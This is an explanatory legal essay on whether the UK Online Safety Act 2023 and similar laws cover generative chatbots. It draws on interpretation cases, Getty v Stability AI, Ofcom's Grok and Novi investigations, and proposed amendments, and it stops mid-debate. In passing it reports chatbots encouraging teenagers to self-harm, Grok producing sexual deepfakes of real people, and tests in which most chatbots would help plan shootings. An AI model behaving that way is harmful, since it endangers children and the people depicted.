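# Whether technology-neutral drafting lets online safety laws reach generative chatbots

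## What is technology-neutral drafting, and how do courts apply old laws to new technology?

Online safety laws require internet companies to reduce the harm their services do to users, especially children. Australia passed one in 2021, the European Union in 2022 and the United Kingdom in 2023, and all three allow heavy fines for companies that don't comply. Legislators mostly wrote these laws in terms of what a service does. A typical clause covers services that let people share material with one another or search the web, whatever software the services use. This is technology-neutral drafting, which means writing a law in terms of functions, effects or conduct without naming a particular technology. Drafters like it because technology changes faster than statutes do. A 1995 law about "bulletin boards" would have been little use for regulating the social networks of 2010.

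Generative chatbots, which compose their own replies to what a person types, are a hard case for this method. Every online safety law has a scope definition, the clause that sets out which services or persons the law applies to. Suppose two chatbots each encourage a fourteen-year-old to stop eating, in the same words. A company built one and offers it to the child directly. A member of the public built the other on a website where anyone can publish a chatbot for strangers to use. If the scope definition depends on whether one user can encounter another user's material, it may well cover the chatbot built by a member of the public but not the company's, although the danger to the child is the same.

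### How a chatbot answers, and four kinds of chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network of billions of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights by running the network over enormous amounts of text until it predicts well how a passage continues. When somebody types a question, the model computes a probability for each word or fragment that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. No person writes the answer, and in the simplest case no document containing it is stored on a server beforehand.

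Many legal definitions assume an older arrangement, in which a person makes content and puts it on a service that shows it to others. With a chatbot, the user supplies a prompt, the company supplies the model, and the answer results from both.

Four kinds of chatbot recur in the legal arguments. A standalone chatbot answers one user from its own model, without searching the live web or sharing with other users. A search-enabled chatbot can query websites or databases while composing an answer, so part of the answer may come from a page somebody else wrote. A platform's owner runs a built-in chatbot inside a service where users also see each other's content, as X does with Grok. On a character service, such as Character.AI, users create chatbots that other users can talk to.

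One model could power all four kinds, and a company can move its product from one kind to another by adding a feature. ChatGPT was a standalone chatbot when OpenAI released it in November 2022 and gained web search later. Scope definitions tend to describe what surrounds the model, which is where the four kinds differ, although the model itself generates any harmful text.

### Three meanings of technology neutrality

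People who call for technology-neutral law want different things. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treated the phrase as a policy one-liner whose parts and possible meanings needed analysis. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found its supporters using it "in a number of divergent senses" and asked whether it achieves what legislators hope for. Three senses of the phrase are relevant to chatbots.

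Here, technology-neutral drafting has its narrowest meaning, which is that the law does not name a technology. Anyone can check this by reading the clause.

In a more ambitious sense, technology neutrality requires a law to treat equivalent technologies alike in its effects. European telecoms law adopted a principle of this sort, under which regulators should neither impose nor favour a particular technology. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) took it to mean that the market, rather than the state, should decide which technologies succeed. They added that judging whether a policy is neutral in this sense requires an economic analysis of its effects, so reading the clause is not enough.

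In the remaining sense, durability, a law is neutral if it keeps working as technology changes, which can be judged only over time.

Careful wording does not guarantee that a law will treat equivalent products equally or remain applicable as technology changes. The clause that separated the two chatbots above named no technology, yet it still treated equivalent products differently. A clause can also avoid every brand name and product type but describe functions as they stood in the year of drafting, assuming a human at each end of every message. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) pointed out that rules that state a result can also leave companies unsure what will satisfy them. How durable a clause is depends in the end on the judges who apply it to things its drafters never saw.

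### The always-speaking presumption in the United Kingdom

British judges start from the always-speaking presumption, the rule that a statute normally applies to circumstances that arise after Parliament passed it. The metaphor began in 1845, when the barrister George Coode argued that drafters could use the present tense instead of the future because a law is "always speaking". Over the following century and a half, lawyers extended the phrase to cover changes in technology, scientific knowledge and social attitudes. The presumption applies even to changes nobody could have foreseen, unless the words of the provision, read in context, clearly tie it to a historic meaning.

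When courts decide whether an old law covers new technology, they use a method from Lord Wilberforce's dissent in *Royal College of Nursing v DHSS* (1981). The Abortion Act 1967 made abortion lawful when "a registered medical practitioner" terminated the pregnancy. Doctors later developed a technique in which a nurse administered a drug over many hours on the instructions of a doctor, who might not be in the room. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three to two that the Act covered the new technique.

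A court deciding whether an old Act covers new facts starts with the facts Parliament knew about when it legislated, and presumes that Parliament aimed its policy at them. The Act may apply to new facts if they belong to the same "genus", or sort of thing, as the old ones. It may also apply if the Act has a clear purpose that the court can fulfil only by extending it. How freely a court may extend an Act depends on what kind of Act it is and how strict its words are. Judges should hesitate where Parliament meant the Act to be narrow, and hesitate much more where the new thing is "different in kind or dimension" from the old. They may never ask what Parliament would have done had it thought of the new case and then supply that answer themselves.

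*Quintavalle* (2003) shows how far this can go. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then found a way to create embryos by cell nuclear replacement, which involves no fertilisation, so on a literal reading the Act left those embryos unregulated. The House of Lords approved Lord Wilberforce's approach and held that the Act applied. It read the phrase about fertilisation as setting when an embryo begins to count as one, not as part of what an embryo is. The judges could do this because the wording allowed that reading.

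Twenty years later the same method led to the opposite result. In *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v News Corporation UK & Ireland Ltd* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that digital editions of *The Times* and *The Sun* were not "newspapers", which were zero-rated for value added tax. The dispute covered editions for e-readers, tablets, phones and websites between 2010 and 2016. The court reached this result even though a tribunal had found that the digital content was fundamentally the same as that of the printed papers, or very similar, and that readers thought so too. The tribunal had also found that the zero rate existed to promote literacy, knowledge and informed public debate, which a tablet edition serves as well as a printed one.

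Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows, writing for the majority, asked what defined a newspaper at the end of 1975, when European law froze the list of zero-rated goods. They decided that a newspaper was a printed physical object that its buyer could read without a separate device. Digital editions had neither feature, and the judges treated this as a difference in kind. They were willing to include papers typeset by computer, papers with colour photographs, and probably papers printed on a substitute for paper. The argument from purpose did not help the publisher much, because a rolling online news service also spreads knowledge, and nobody suggested that it was a newspaper. European law also required a strict reading of tax exemptions, so the presumption had less scope than usual. By the time of the judgment, ministers had made an order extending the zero rate to electronic newspapers from 1 May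 2020.

The newspaper case concerned a tax exemption, and courts have long read tax provisions more narrowly than protective ones. When bicycles were new, judges held in 1879 that a bicycle was a "carriage" for the offence of furious driving, and in 1880 that it was not one for the purpose of charging a road toll. Lord Halsbury later explained that a law protecting the public deserves the widest possible scope, while a taxing Act does not. Online safety laws protect the public, so a provider could not expect to win by citing the newspaper case alone.

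The fifth judge, Lord Leggatt, agreed with the result but doubted the presumption. He thought a statute should be no more or less likely to apply to an invention because the invention came later. A word keeps the meaning it had when Parliament used it, but the set of things it covers can grow. A rule against vehicles in a park raises the same question about skateboards whether it was written before or after they were invented. Scholars have since argued that the metaphor covers several different ideas. *Applying Laws Across Time* (2024) sets out at least four types of principle that go by the name, each responding to a different issue.

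The disagreement matters for chatbots because the UK Parliament passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Parliament could therefore have known about chatbots, which weakens any argument that the Act must be stretched to cover an unforeseen invention. On Lord Leggatt's approach, the date would matter less, and the main question would be whether the chatbot fits the Act's words, read in light of their purpose. On either approach, a court could not remove a requirement from the scope definition merely because doing so would protect more children.

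### A generative model in court: Getty Images v Stability AI

The English High Court has already applied these methods to generative AI in a copyright case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), decided on 4 November. Getty Images, a picture agency, complained that Stability AI had used Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself before the judgment because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom.

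The remaining argument concerned two expressions in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The Act makes it unlawful to import into the country, or distribute in the course of business, an "article" that one knows or has reason to believe is an "infringing copy" of a protected work. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that people in Britain had imported the model by downloading it, and that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures.

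Stability replied that an article must be tangible, and that a file of weights sent over the internet is not. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this and held that an "article" could be intangible. The Act doesn't define "article" and the word has several meanings, so she looked at the provisions around it. The Act's account of copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", which in 1988 meant floppy disks and magnetic tape. She held that cloud storage is a new set of facts of the same kind, and that covering it serves the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners. Parliament could not have deliberately left out intangible storage, she reasoned, because on Stability's own account it had not yet been invented.

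Getty nevertheless lost on the other expression. The judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have been a copy. She relied on an earlier case about a memory chip that stored a copyright work for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy only for that time. The weights of Stable Diffusion had never stored Getty's pictures, only statistical patterns that the training process drew from them. The expert evidence put one training dataset at about 220 terabytes and the weights of an early version of the model at 3.44 gigabytes, far too small to contain the images. Getty argued that this reading would let companies train a model abroad in ways that would be unlawful in the UK and then import it. The judge answered that if the model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have intended the section to cover it.

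The experts agreed that such models can sometimes memorise a training image and reproduce it almost exactly, but Getty did not contend that this had happened to its own works, so the ruling leaves open the case of a model that has memorised something. In a further ruling of 16 December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She described the meaning of "infringing copy" as a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and noted that no court had considered it before in relation to an AI model. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal. The High Court's reading stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it.

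The two halves of the judgment are a useful guide to how a court might treat a chatbot. "Article" was a general word that did not depend on any particular medium, so the judge could extend it to one that nobody had in mind in 1988. "Infringing copy" contained a condition about what the thing had to be, and Getty could not satisfy it by relying on the novelty of the model or the purpose of the Act. Scope definitions in online safety laws contain both general words and conditions. "Content" and "service" are general words that can easily cover a chatbot's answers. A requirement that another user generated the content is a condition, and a standalone chatbot has no other user to meet it.

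### How American courts do it

Courts in the United States have no always-speaking presumption under that name. They ask what a statute's words ordinarily meant when Congress enacted them, then apply that meaning to present-day facts. In *Wisconsin Central v United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five to four that a 1937 tax on railway workers' "money remuneration" did not apply to stock options, because in 1937 "money" meant a medium of exchange, and shares are not one. The majority added that electronic payment of wages would count as money today, however rare it was in 1937. On this approach a word's meaning stays fixed but can cover new things, which is very close to Lord Leggatt's view. The two countries therefore differ less than their vocabulary suggests.

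A sharper difference used to be who interpreted the statute. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts that found a federal statute silent or ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. An agency could therefore apply an old statute to a new technology even if the courts would have read the words differently. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion. Rulings made under the old doctrine remain in force.

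A US federal agency can apply an existing statute to chatbots only if the best reading of the statute covers them or the statute expressly gives the agency that power. An ambiguous statute is not enough. A British regulator is in a broadly similar position. It can publish its opinion on which services are in scope, and companies will usually plan around that opinion, but if someone challenges it, a court decides what the Act means.

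### Criminal statutes

Courts in both countries are more cautious when a statute creates a crime, because people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. In the United States, the rule of lenity requires courts to resolve real doubt about what a criminal statute covers in the defendant's favour. The classic example is *McBoyle v United States* (1931). McBoyle had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be flown across state lines, and prosecutors charged him under a 1919 Act about stolen motor vehicles. The Act listed cars, lorries and motorcycles, and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Those words literally cover an aeroplane, but the Supreme Court quashed the conviction because in everyday speech a vehicle is something that runs on land. Justice Holmes also observed that aeroplanes were well known in 1919 and that nobody had mentioned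 them in the congressional debates. A chatbot provider's lawyer could make the same observation about any statute that a legislature passed after 2022 without mentioning chatbots.

British judges have read old criminal statutes both narrowly and broadly. In *R v Munks* (1964) a man had wired a French window so that his wife would get a severe electric shock when she opened it. The Offences against the Person Act 1861 made it a crime to set a "spring gun, mantrap, or other engine", and the appeal judges quashed his conviction because they thought an engine had to be a mechanical device. Lord Leggatt has since criticised them for using the word's modern meaning, when in 1861 it covered any product of human ingenuity. He accepted that strict construction might have justified a narrow reading if the word had been ambiguous in 1861. In *R v Ireland* (1998) the House of Lords held that "bodily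 harm", in the same Act, includes psychiatric illness. The 1879 ruling that a bicycle was a carriage also applied a criminal statute.

Strict construction decides cases only where a law's words and purpose leave genuine doubt. In those cases, the provider of a borderline chatbot has a stronger argument against prosecution than against a regulator who only wants it to assess the risks to children.

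## Which chatbots did the UK Online Safety Act cover as passed in 2023?

The *Online Safety Act 2023* puts duties on providers of three types of internet service: user-to-user services, such as social networks, where people can come across other users' content; search services, which are or include a search engine; and services on which the provider itself publishes pornographic images, video or audio. None of the definitions mentions chatbots, although some mention bots and automated tools.

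Part 3 of the Act, which covers user-to-user and search services, is much more demanding than Part 5, which covers pornography. Under Part 3, providers must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and protect children from material that is legal but harmful to them. Part 5 requires little more than an effective age check. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces both parts and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

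Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she hates herself, and it replies with a message encouraging her to hurt herself. If another teenager had posted that message on a social network, the Act would require the network to protect her from it. The chatbot's provider has such a duty only if the Act regulates the service and the message is a kind of content to which the duties apply. Section 91 lists the content that concerns Ofcom: user-generated content, search content, fraudulent advertisements and pornography from the provider. The message is neither an advertisement nor pornography, so the duties apply only if it is user-generated content or search content.

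For the four kinds of chatbot, the definitions give these results.

| Kind of chatbot | Does the Act regulate the service? | Do the duties apply to the message? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | No | No | "another user" (section 3) |
| Search-enabled | Yes, if it searches more than one website or database, though control of the search engine may matter | Only if the message came from a search | "by operation of the search engine" (section 57) |
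| Built-in | Yes, because of the platform around it | Not in a private chat; unclear in a public reply | "applied by the user" and "controlled by or on behalf of the provider" (section 55) |
| Character service | Yes | Disputed | "generated" and "another user" (section 55) |

### The need for another user

Under section 3 of the Act, a service is a user-to-user service if content that one user generates, uploads or shares there "may be encountered by another user". The Act defines content as anything communicated by means of an internet service, publicly or privately, and encountering it as reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it. A chatbot's message easily fits these definitions, but a standalone chatbot is not a user-to-user service because each conversation has only one user. The company's employees may read the conversation later, but the Act does not count people as users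 while they are working for the provider.

A service counts as user-to-user if it has a function for sharing content between users, even if nobody uses that function or very little of the service's content comes from users. A company can therefore turn a standalone chatbot into a user-to-user service by adding one feature. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gave the example of a group chat in which several people talk to a chatbot at once. Ofcom wrote the letter after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users had also made chatbots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

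*The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, treated the companion app Replika as outside the Act's user-to-user category because each user talks to an AI companion alone. The firm compared this to a game in which players never meet. It considered another companion app, GirlfriendGPT, probably a user-to-user service because users can share the characters they make. The firm added that other people need only be able to see the content, whether or not its maker wanted them to.

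A service can meet this definition even if not every reply on it is user-generated content. Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, an item counts as user-generated content only if a user generated, uploaded or shared that item and another user is able to encounter it. Under section 3, a sharing function is enough for a service to qualify, but section 55 has no equivalent rule for content. If a chatbot offers group chats but the girl talks to it alone, the Act regulates the service, though its duties probably do not extend to the message.

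Ofcom has left some doubt about whether a share button brings every image a chatbot generates into scope, or only those that users share. In a February statement on chatbots, Ofcom (2026) wrote that generated images are in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot". Read literally, that includes every image on a service with a sharing function. In a note to the same statement, Ofcom described user-generated content as "shared by users with each other", which would leave out images that users kept private.

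### When a platform's own chatbot replies in public

A chatbot built into a user-to-user service is part of that service. If a user asks it a question in a private window, nobody else can encounter the reply, so the Act's duties don't cover it. If the user asks in a public thread and the chatbot answers there, thousands of people may see the reply, but the duties cover it only if a user generated it.

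Section 55(4) treats content as the user's own if it came from "software or an automated tool applied by the user". It also treats a bot as a user if the bot interacts with user-generated content and is not "controlled by or on behalf of the provider". This second rule fits an automated account that an outsider runs on a social network, but excludes a chatbot that the platform's owner runs.

Taylor Wessing concluded that posts from a provider's own account are not user-generated content, whether software or employees write them. The platform might still have to consider the chatbot when it assesses risks. But the firm doubted that the platform would have any content to act on, because on a user-to-user service the Act limits "illegal content" and "content harmful to children" to user-generated content.

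The rule about tools could lead to the opposite answer, because the girl typed the question and so perhaps applied the tool to generate the reply. Taylor Wessing observed, when discussing bots that users bring to a platform, that this rule depends on who applies the tool, not who controls it. That reading suits a picture that a user ordered in detail better than advice that a frightened teenager never asked for. Who generated the chatbot's answer no longer matters once any user reposts it, because Ofcom regulates AI-generated material that users share in the same way as human-made material.

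### Who generates a character's reply?

On a character service, a user typically writes a character's name, personality and opening line, and the company's model then plays the character in conversations with other users. The name and opening line are clearly user-generated content, since one user wrote them and others see them. That is enough to make the service a user-to-user service. Ofcom went further in its letter, stating that any text, images or videos these "user chatbots" create are also user-generated content.

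Rei-Anderson (2026), a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, called this interpretation questionable in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, relying on the condition that another user may encounter the content. A reply that stays inside one person's chat with a bot has a single reader, so it "would likely not qualify for regulation at all".

Whether Rei-Anderson is right depends on who generated the reply. If the girl generated it by prompting the tool, the Act does not cover it, because nobody else sees it. If the character's creator generated it by writing the character and offering it to the public, the Act does cover it, because the girl is then another user who encounters it. The Act also covers the reply if the character itself counts as a user. Ofcom did not explain in its letter which of these interpretations it had in mind.

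Both routes to Ofcom's conclusion have weaknesses. Saying that the creator "generated" the character's answer stretches the usual meaning of the word, because the creator is absent from the conversation, does not know what the girl typed and never sees the answer. The character can be a user only if the provider does not control it, but the provider hosts the character, runs the model behind it and can delete it at any time.

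Ofcom's case is stronger when the creator designed the character to do harm. Someone who writes a character that praises self-harm, and publishes it for strangers to talk to, has done something very close to posting the message themselves. The Act's general purpose, under section 1, is to make internet services safer for people in the United Kingdom. A court could serve that purpose, without striking out any words, by accepting that the creator generated the reply. The House of Lords took a similar approach to the definition of an embryo in *Quintavalle*. Ofcom's reading would be harder to accept where the creator wrote a harmless character and nothing in its description prompted the model's harmful message.

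### When a chatbot searches

Section 229 defines a search engine as a service or function that enables a person to search some or all websites or databases, and excludes services that search just one. In its letter, Ofcom gave the example of a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums, which would make it a search service. A shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own catalogue would not be one. A standalone chatbot is not one either, because even if its model's weights counted as a database, it would be searching only one.

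The duties cover search content, which section 57 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines as content that users may encounter in or via search results. Search results are content that the service presents "by operation of the search engine" in response to a user's request. Search content includes a page that the user reaches by clicking on a result, but not what they go on to find from that page. Users can search by any means, including text, images or speech, so a request typed into a chat window can qualify.

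If the chatbot ran a search, found a forum that promotes self-harm and repeated the forum's advice to the girl, the message she received could well be search content. Taylor Wessing noted that search results need not be copies of other people's material, so a summary written by the model could qualify. If the model composed the same message without running a search, no search engine was operating and the message would not be search content. Ofcom took this position in its February statement, which put one-to-one conversations that involve no searching or sharing outside Part 3. In many chatbots the software decides whether to run a search for each reply, so one reply may be search content and the next may not, and the user may have no way of knowing which is which.

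Rei-Anderson doubted that even a reply based on a search would always count, because the Act requires a search request "made by the user". In a chatbot, the model often writes the queries. The doubt is weak when somebody asks a chatbot to find something, since that is a search request in the ordinary sense. It is stronger for the girl, who confided in the chatbot and may not have known that it was looking anything up.

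The Act's reach is also uncertain for chatbots that rely on another company's search engine. Under section 229(2), a service does not "include" a search engine if whoever controls the engine controls no other part of the service. A chatbot company that buys its results from an outside supplier could argue that it is only a customer. However, under the Act, the provider of a search service is whoever controls the operations that let users make search requests and that generate the responses, and the chatbot company controls the responses. Taylor Wessing regarded the question as unanswered. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper on AI search, expressly took no view on whether any particular company provides a regulated search service.

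The exception for journalism also does not cover a chatbot's summary of a news article. Search content excludes material on a recognised news publisher's website and articles that a service reproduces in full, but a summary is neither. Oddly, the duties could then apply to a summary of a newspaper report on self-harm but not to the report itself.

### The pornography provisions

The pornography provisions of the *Online Safety Act 2023* cover standalone chatbots. Section 79 applies to pornographic content that a provider publishes or displays, including through an automated tool on its service. It expressly includes content that a tool generates "in response to a prompt by a user", even if only that user can see or hear it, "no matter for how short a time". Under section 226(15), whoever makes the tool available counts as having control over what it generates, which addresses the defence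 that the user, not the company, chose the picture.

Part 5 can apply to the provider even if its service has no user-to-user or search function, but the service must have a link with the United Kingdom, meaning a significant number of UK users or a UK target market. The provider must then use age checks that are highly effective at telling whether someone is a child, and keep a written record of how it does so.

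Part 5 also excludes content that consists only of text, so a chatbot can write erotic stories for a child without breaching it, though a spoken version could be in scope. For the content it does cover, Part 5 only requires companies to keep children away. A company whose image generator makes sexual pictures of real people without their consent can therefore comply by checking that the person asking for them is an adult.

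The clause about prompts also matters for the rest of the Act. It shows that in 2023 Parliament knew software could generate content for one person to see, and knew how to draft for it, but Part 3 has no equivalent. A court would therefore find it hard to dismiss the words "another user" as a drafting accident. The judge in *Getty* could reason that Parliament had not deliberately left out something nobody had yet invented, but a provider of a standalone chatbot could reply that Parliament had considered one-to-one generation when it passed this Act, and covered it only for pornography.

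### Exemptions

Schedule 1 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* exempts some user-to-user and search services, and several of the exemptions matter for chatbots that organisations set up for their own people. A company's internal assistant is exempt if only its staff and others they authorise can use it for the business, even if they share conversations with each other. The Act counts an educational institution as a business for this purpose, and its pupils can be among the authorised users. Separate exemptions cover services that public bodies provide in carrying out public functions and services that schools and childcare providers run for education or childcare.

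A site is also exempt if its users can only comment on, rate or react to what the provider publishes. Material that the provider publishes using an automated tool counts as the provider's own, so a website of AI-written stories with a comments section below each one would be exempt unless it published pornography. Part 3 would not apply even if the girl's message appeared there as a story and hundreds of readers commented on it.

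### Ofcom's three tests

There was still confusion in Parliament in November 2025 about whether the Act covered generative AI. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*, a copy of a House of Commons debate, records the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complaining that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on this. A month later, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) stated that a chatbot is outside the Act's scope if and only if it meets three conditions: it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies, and cannot generate pornographic content.

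The three conditions are a fair summary of the definitions of services. They are slightly stricter than the Act on pornography, since Part 5 applies only where pornographic images, video or audio are "published or displayed", not wherever a tool might produce them. The bigger risk is that people will assume a chatbot that fails one of the conditions has to be safe in everything it generates. Ofcom corrected that impression in its February statement, explaining that the Act may regulate a chatbot without regulating all of its content.

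A chatbot that can search the web, such as OpenAI's or Google's, may well be a search service. The company would then have to assess and reduce the risks of its search results, but it would have no Part 3 duty about what the model writes for one person without searching. It could therefore be a regulated provider with a full set of risk assessments and still owe the girl no duty over the message.

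### Do the duties suit a machine that writes its own content?

Rei-Anderson's deeper objection was that Parliament designed the Act to make platforms limit the spread of harmful material, whereas chatbots harm people mainly by generating it. This objection would apply even if every chatbot were in scope. Risk assessments must consider the algorithms a service uses and how easily, quickly and widely it may spread content. The Act uses the word "algorithm" 22 times without defining it. Rei-Anderson thought that in this context it probably meant the software that selects what social media users see, and perhaps not a language model.

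Several parts of the Act apply even when content does not spread between users. Providers must take proportionate measures in the design or operation of a service to prevent people from encountering the worst illegal content, and one person reading one message has encountered it. They must also reduce the risk that people will use the service to commit certain serious offences, a duty that fits a tool that makes illegal images on request. The Act's definition of harm covers harm from the nature of content as well as from its dissemination. It includes the cumulative harm of encountering something repeatedly, which could result from weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot.

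Other duties fit poorly. A platform must minimise the time illegal content is present and take it down quickly once somebody reports it, but the girl would have read the message before anyone could report it. It is also uncertain whether the message is illegal, because the offence of encouraging self-harm requires intention. The Act provides that content from a bot can amount to an offence, but Taylor Wessing pointed out that this covers the act and not the state of mind. The firm thought it easier to infer intention from a bot that follows fixed rules than from a model whose replies are hard to predict. The duties to protect children avoid this problem because they depend on the effect of the content, not its author's state of mind.

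Rei-Anderson also warned that if regulators applied the duties energetically, a company might feel obliged to monitor private conversations. Hugging Face, a site from which people download AI models, might have to check each model it hosts for the illegal things it could produce. These are arguments for writing new duties before extending the Act, and they leave open whether the present definitions cover a given chatbot.

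### Grok inside and outside X

In January 2026, Ofcom had to consider how the Act's definitions applied to one model, Grok, on two services. People were using the Grok account on X to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and the pictures were appearing on X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It also considered investigating xAI, which provides Grok through a separate website and app that Ofcom calls the standalone Grok service.

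On 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate whether the separate Grok service had created illegal images. Images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet are in scope only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with one another on the service. The separate Grok service can search the web, so it may be a search service in other respects, but an image it generates from a prompt is not a search result. Ofcom was still examining whether to investigate xAI over age checks under Part 5. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, logged the announcement as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, which is broader than Ofcom's decision.

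Someone could thus get a sexual picture of a classmate from the same model on X or in the Grok app, but the legal consequences for the company differed. If others could see the picture on X, X had duties to prevent and remove it. If the person made it in the Grok app and did not share it, Ofcom could not act against xAI under Part 3. For individuals, sharing such a picture without consent was already a criminal offence, and from 6 February it was also an offence to create or request one.

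Even on X, the duties may not cover everything Grok produced. Grok is the platform's own chatbot, so it is not a user, and the status of its public replies depends on whether prompting it counts as applying a tool. Ofcom could avoid the question by focusing on pictures that users posted themselves. It has not published its reasoning on this.

Ofcom has since narrowed the investigation to concentrate on illegal content. In February and March its researchers tested Grok on X using accounts that Ofcom controlled. By October Ofcom had found that pornography behind X's age checks was sometimes visible to accounts that had not passed them, according to that month's update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), named after X's provider. This happened only in specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom stopped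 pursuing the duties to protect children without making any findings on them. In October it planned to publish another update before the end of the year. At the start of December 2026 the case was still open, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision.

The government shares Ofcom's view of the gap. In its press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (8 December 2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport accepted that two chatbots posing a similar risk can come with different protections. It was consulting on how to use a new power to extend the Act. Parliament had granted it that power earlier that year.

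### Novi, and the lack of a court ruling

Three days after it began investigating X, Ofcom opened a case about Novi Ltd, a much smaller company that it described as the provider of an AI character companion chatbot service (Ofcom, 2026). According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom was concerned that Novi's site, Joi.com, did not have effective age checks to keep children away from pornography.

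Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), cites sections 12 and 36, which belong to Part 3, although Part 5 would seem the obvious basis for such a case. Section 12 contains the duties to protect children on user-to-user services, and section 36 requires a provider to assess whether children are likely to use its service. Ofcom first checked sites that publish their own pornography, then in July 2025 widened that work to services that allow user-generated pornography. It appears to be treating Joi.com as one of these, although it has not published its reasons.

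This choice makes the argument about characters relevant to an actual case. Under section 79(7), user-generated pornography cannot also be provider pornography, so each picture falls under one part or the other. If Rei-Anderson is right about private chats, a picture that a character sends to one user is not user-generated and falls under Part 5, which still requires an age check. A company in Novi's position would then have to keep children out whichever reading is correct. Part 5 has no equivalent requirement for the girl's message, which has no protection if it is not user-generated. The Novi case was still open in June 2026.

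Ofcom has already fined the provider of a generative tool, an AI "nudification" site that makes people in photographs appear naked, for failing to have robust age checks. According to a January 2026 note by the law firm Katten, *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, this was one of six fines under the Act, and Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the Act covers a chatbot or the replies it generates. Lawyers outside Ofcom have disagreed with part of its reading of the Act. A company that Ofcom fines can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which would have to decide for itself what it means for a user to generate a reply that a model wrote.

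## How is the UK extending the Act to the remaining chatbots?

On 16 February 2026, the government promised to close the gap by putting chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties (law firm Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). The promise came within two weeks of Ofcom's announcement that it could not investigate the separate Grok service over generated images. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said, "Technology is moving really fast, and the law has got to keep up" (Help Net Security, *UK sets course for stricter AI chatbot regulation*).

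On 2 March, ministers proposed adding a power to the Crime and Policing Bill, which dealt mostly with matters such as knife crime and protest and was nearing the end of its time in the House of Lords. The power would let them amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, a form of secondary legislation, without a new Act. The ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The new power would not regulate any chatbot by itself. Ministers would consult first and then write the rules.

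### Baroness Kidron's criminal offence

Baroness Kidron, a peer with no party who founded the children's charity 5Rights, wanted Parliament to act at once and proposed a set of amendments that would make it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot. Amendment 422D, printed in full in Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produced language promoting terrorism, threatened national security or encouraged activity that threatened public safety. It would also have been an offence to supply a chatbot without first assessing the risk of such content, or to release one without acting on a risk that the assessment had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. According to Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer whose speech is also in Parallel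 Parliament, the full set of amendments would also have outlawed coercive design and made senior executives personally liable.

Kidron defined an AI chatbot as a generative AI system designed to respond to commands or hold conversations in a way that "mimics a human". The definition did not require another user or a search, so it would have covered a standalone chatbot.

She argued mainly that a family whose child is in danger has nobody to turn to, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person. A criminal offence would have given the police a company or an executive to investigate. She spoke of Sewell Setzer, the American teenager whose death prompted Ofcom's 2024 letter and whose mother had come to Parliament earlier that month. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight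 out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings.

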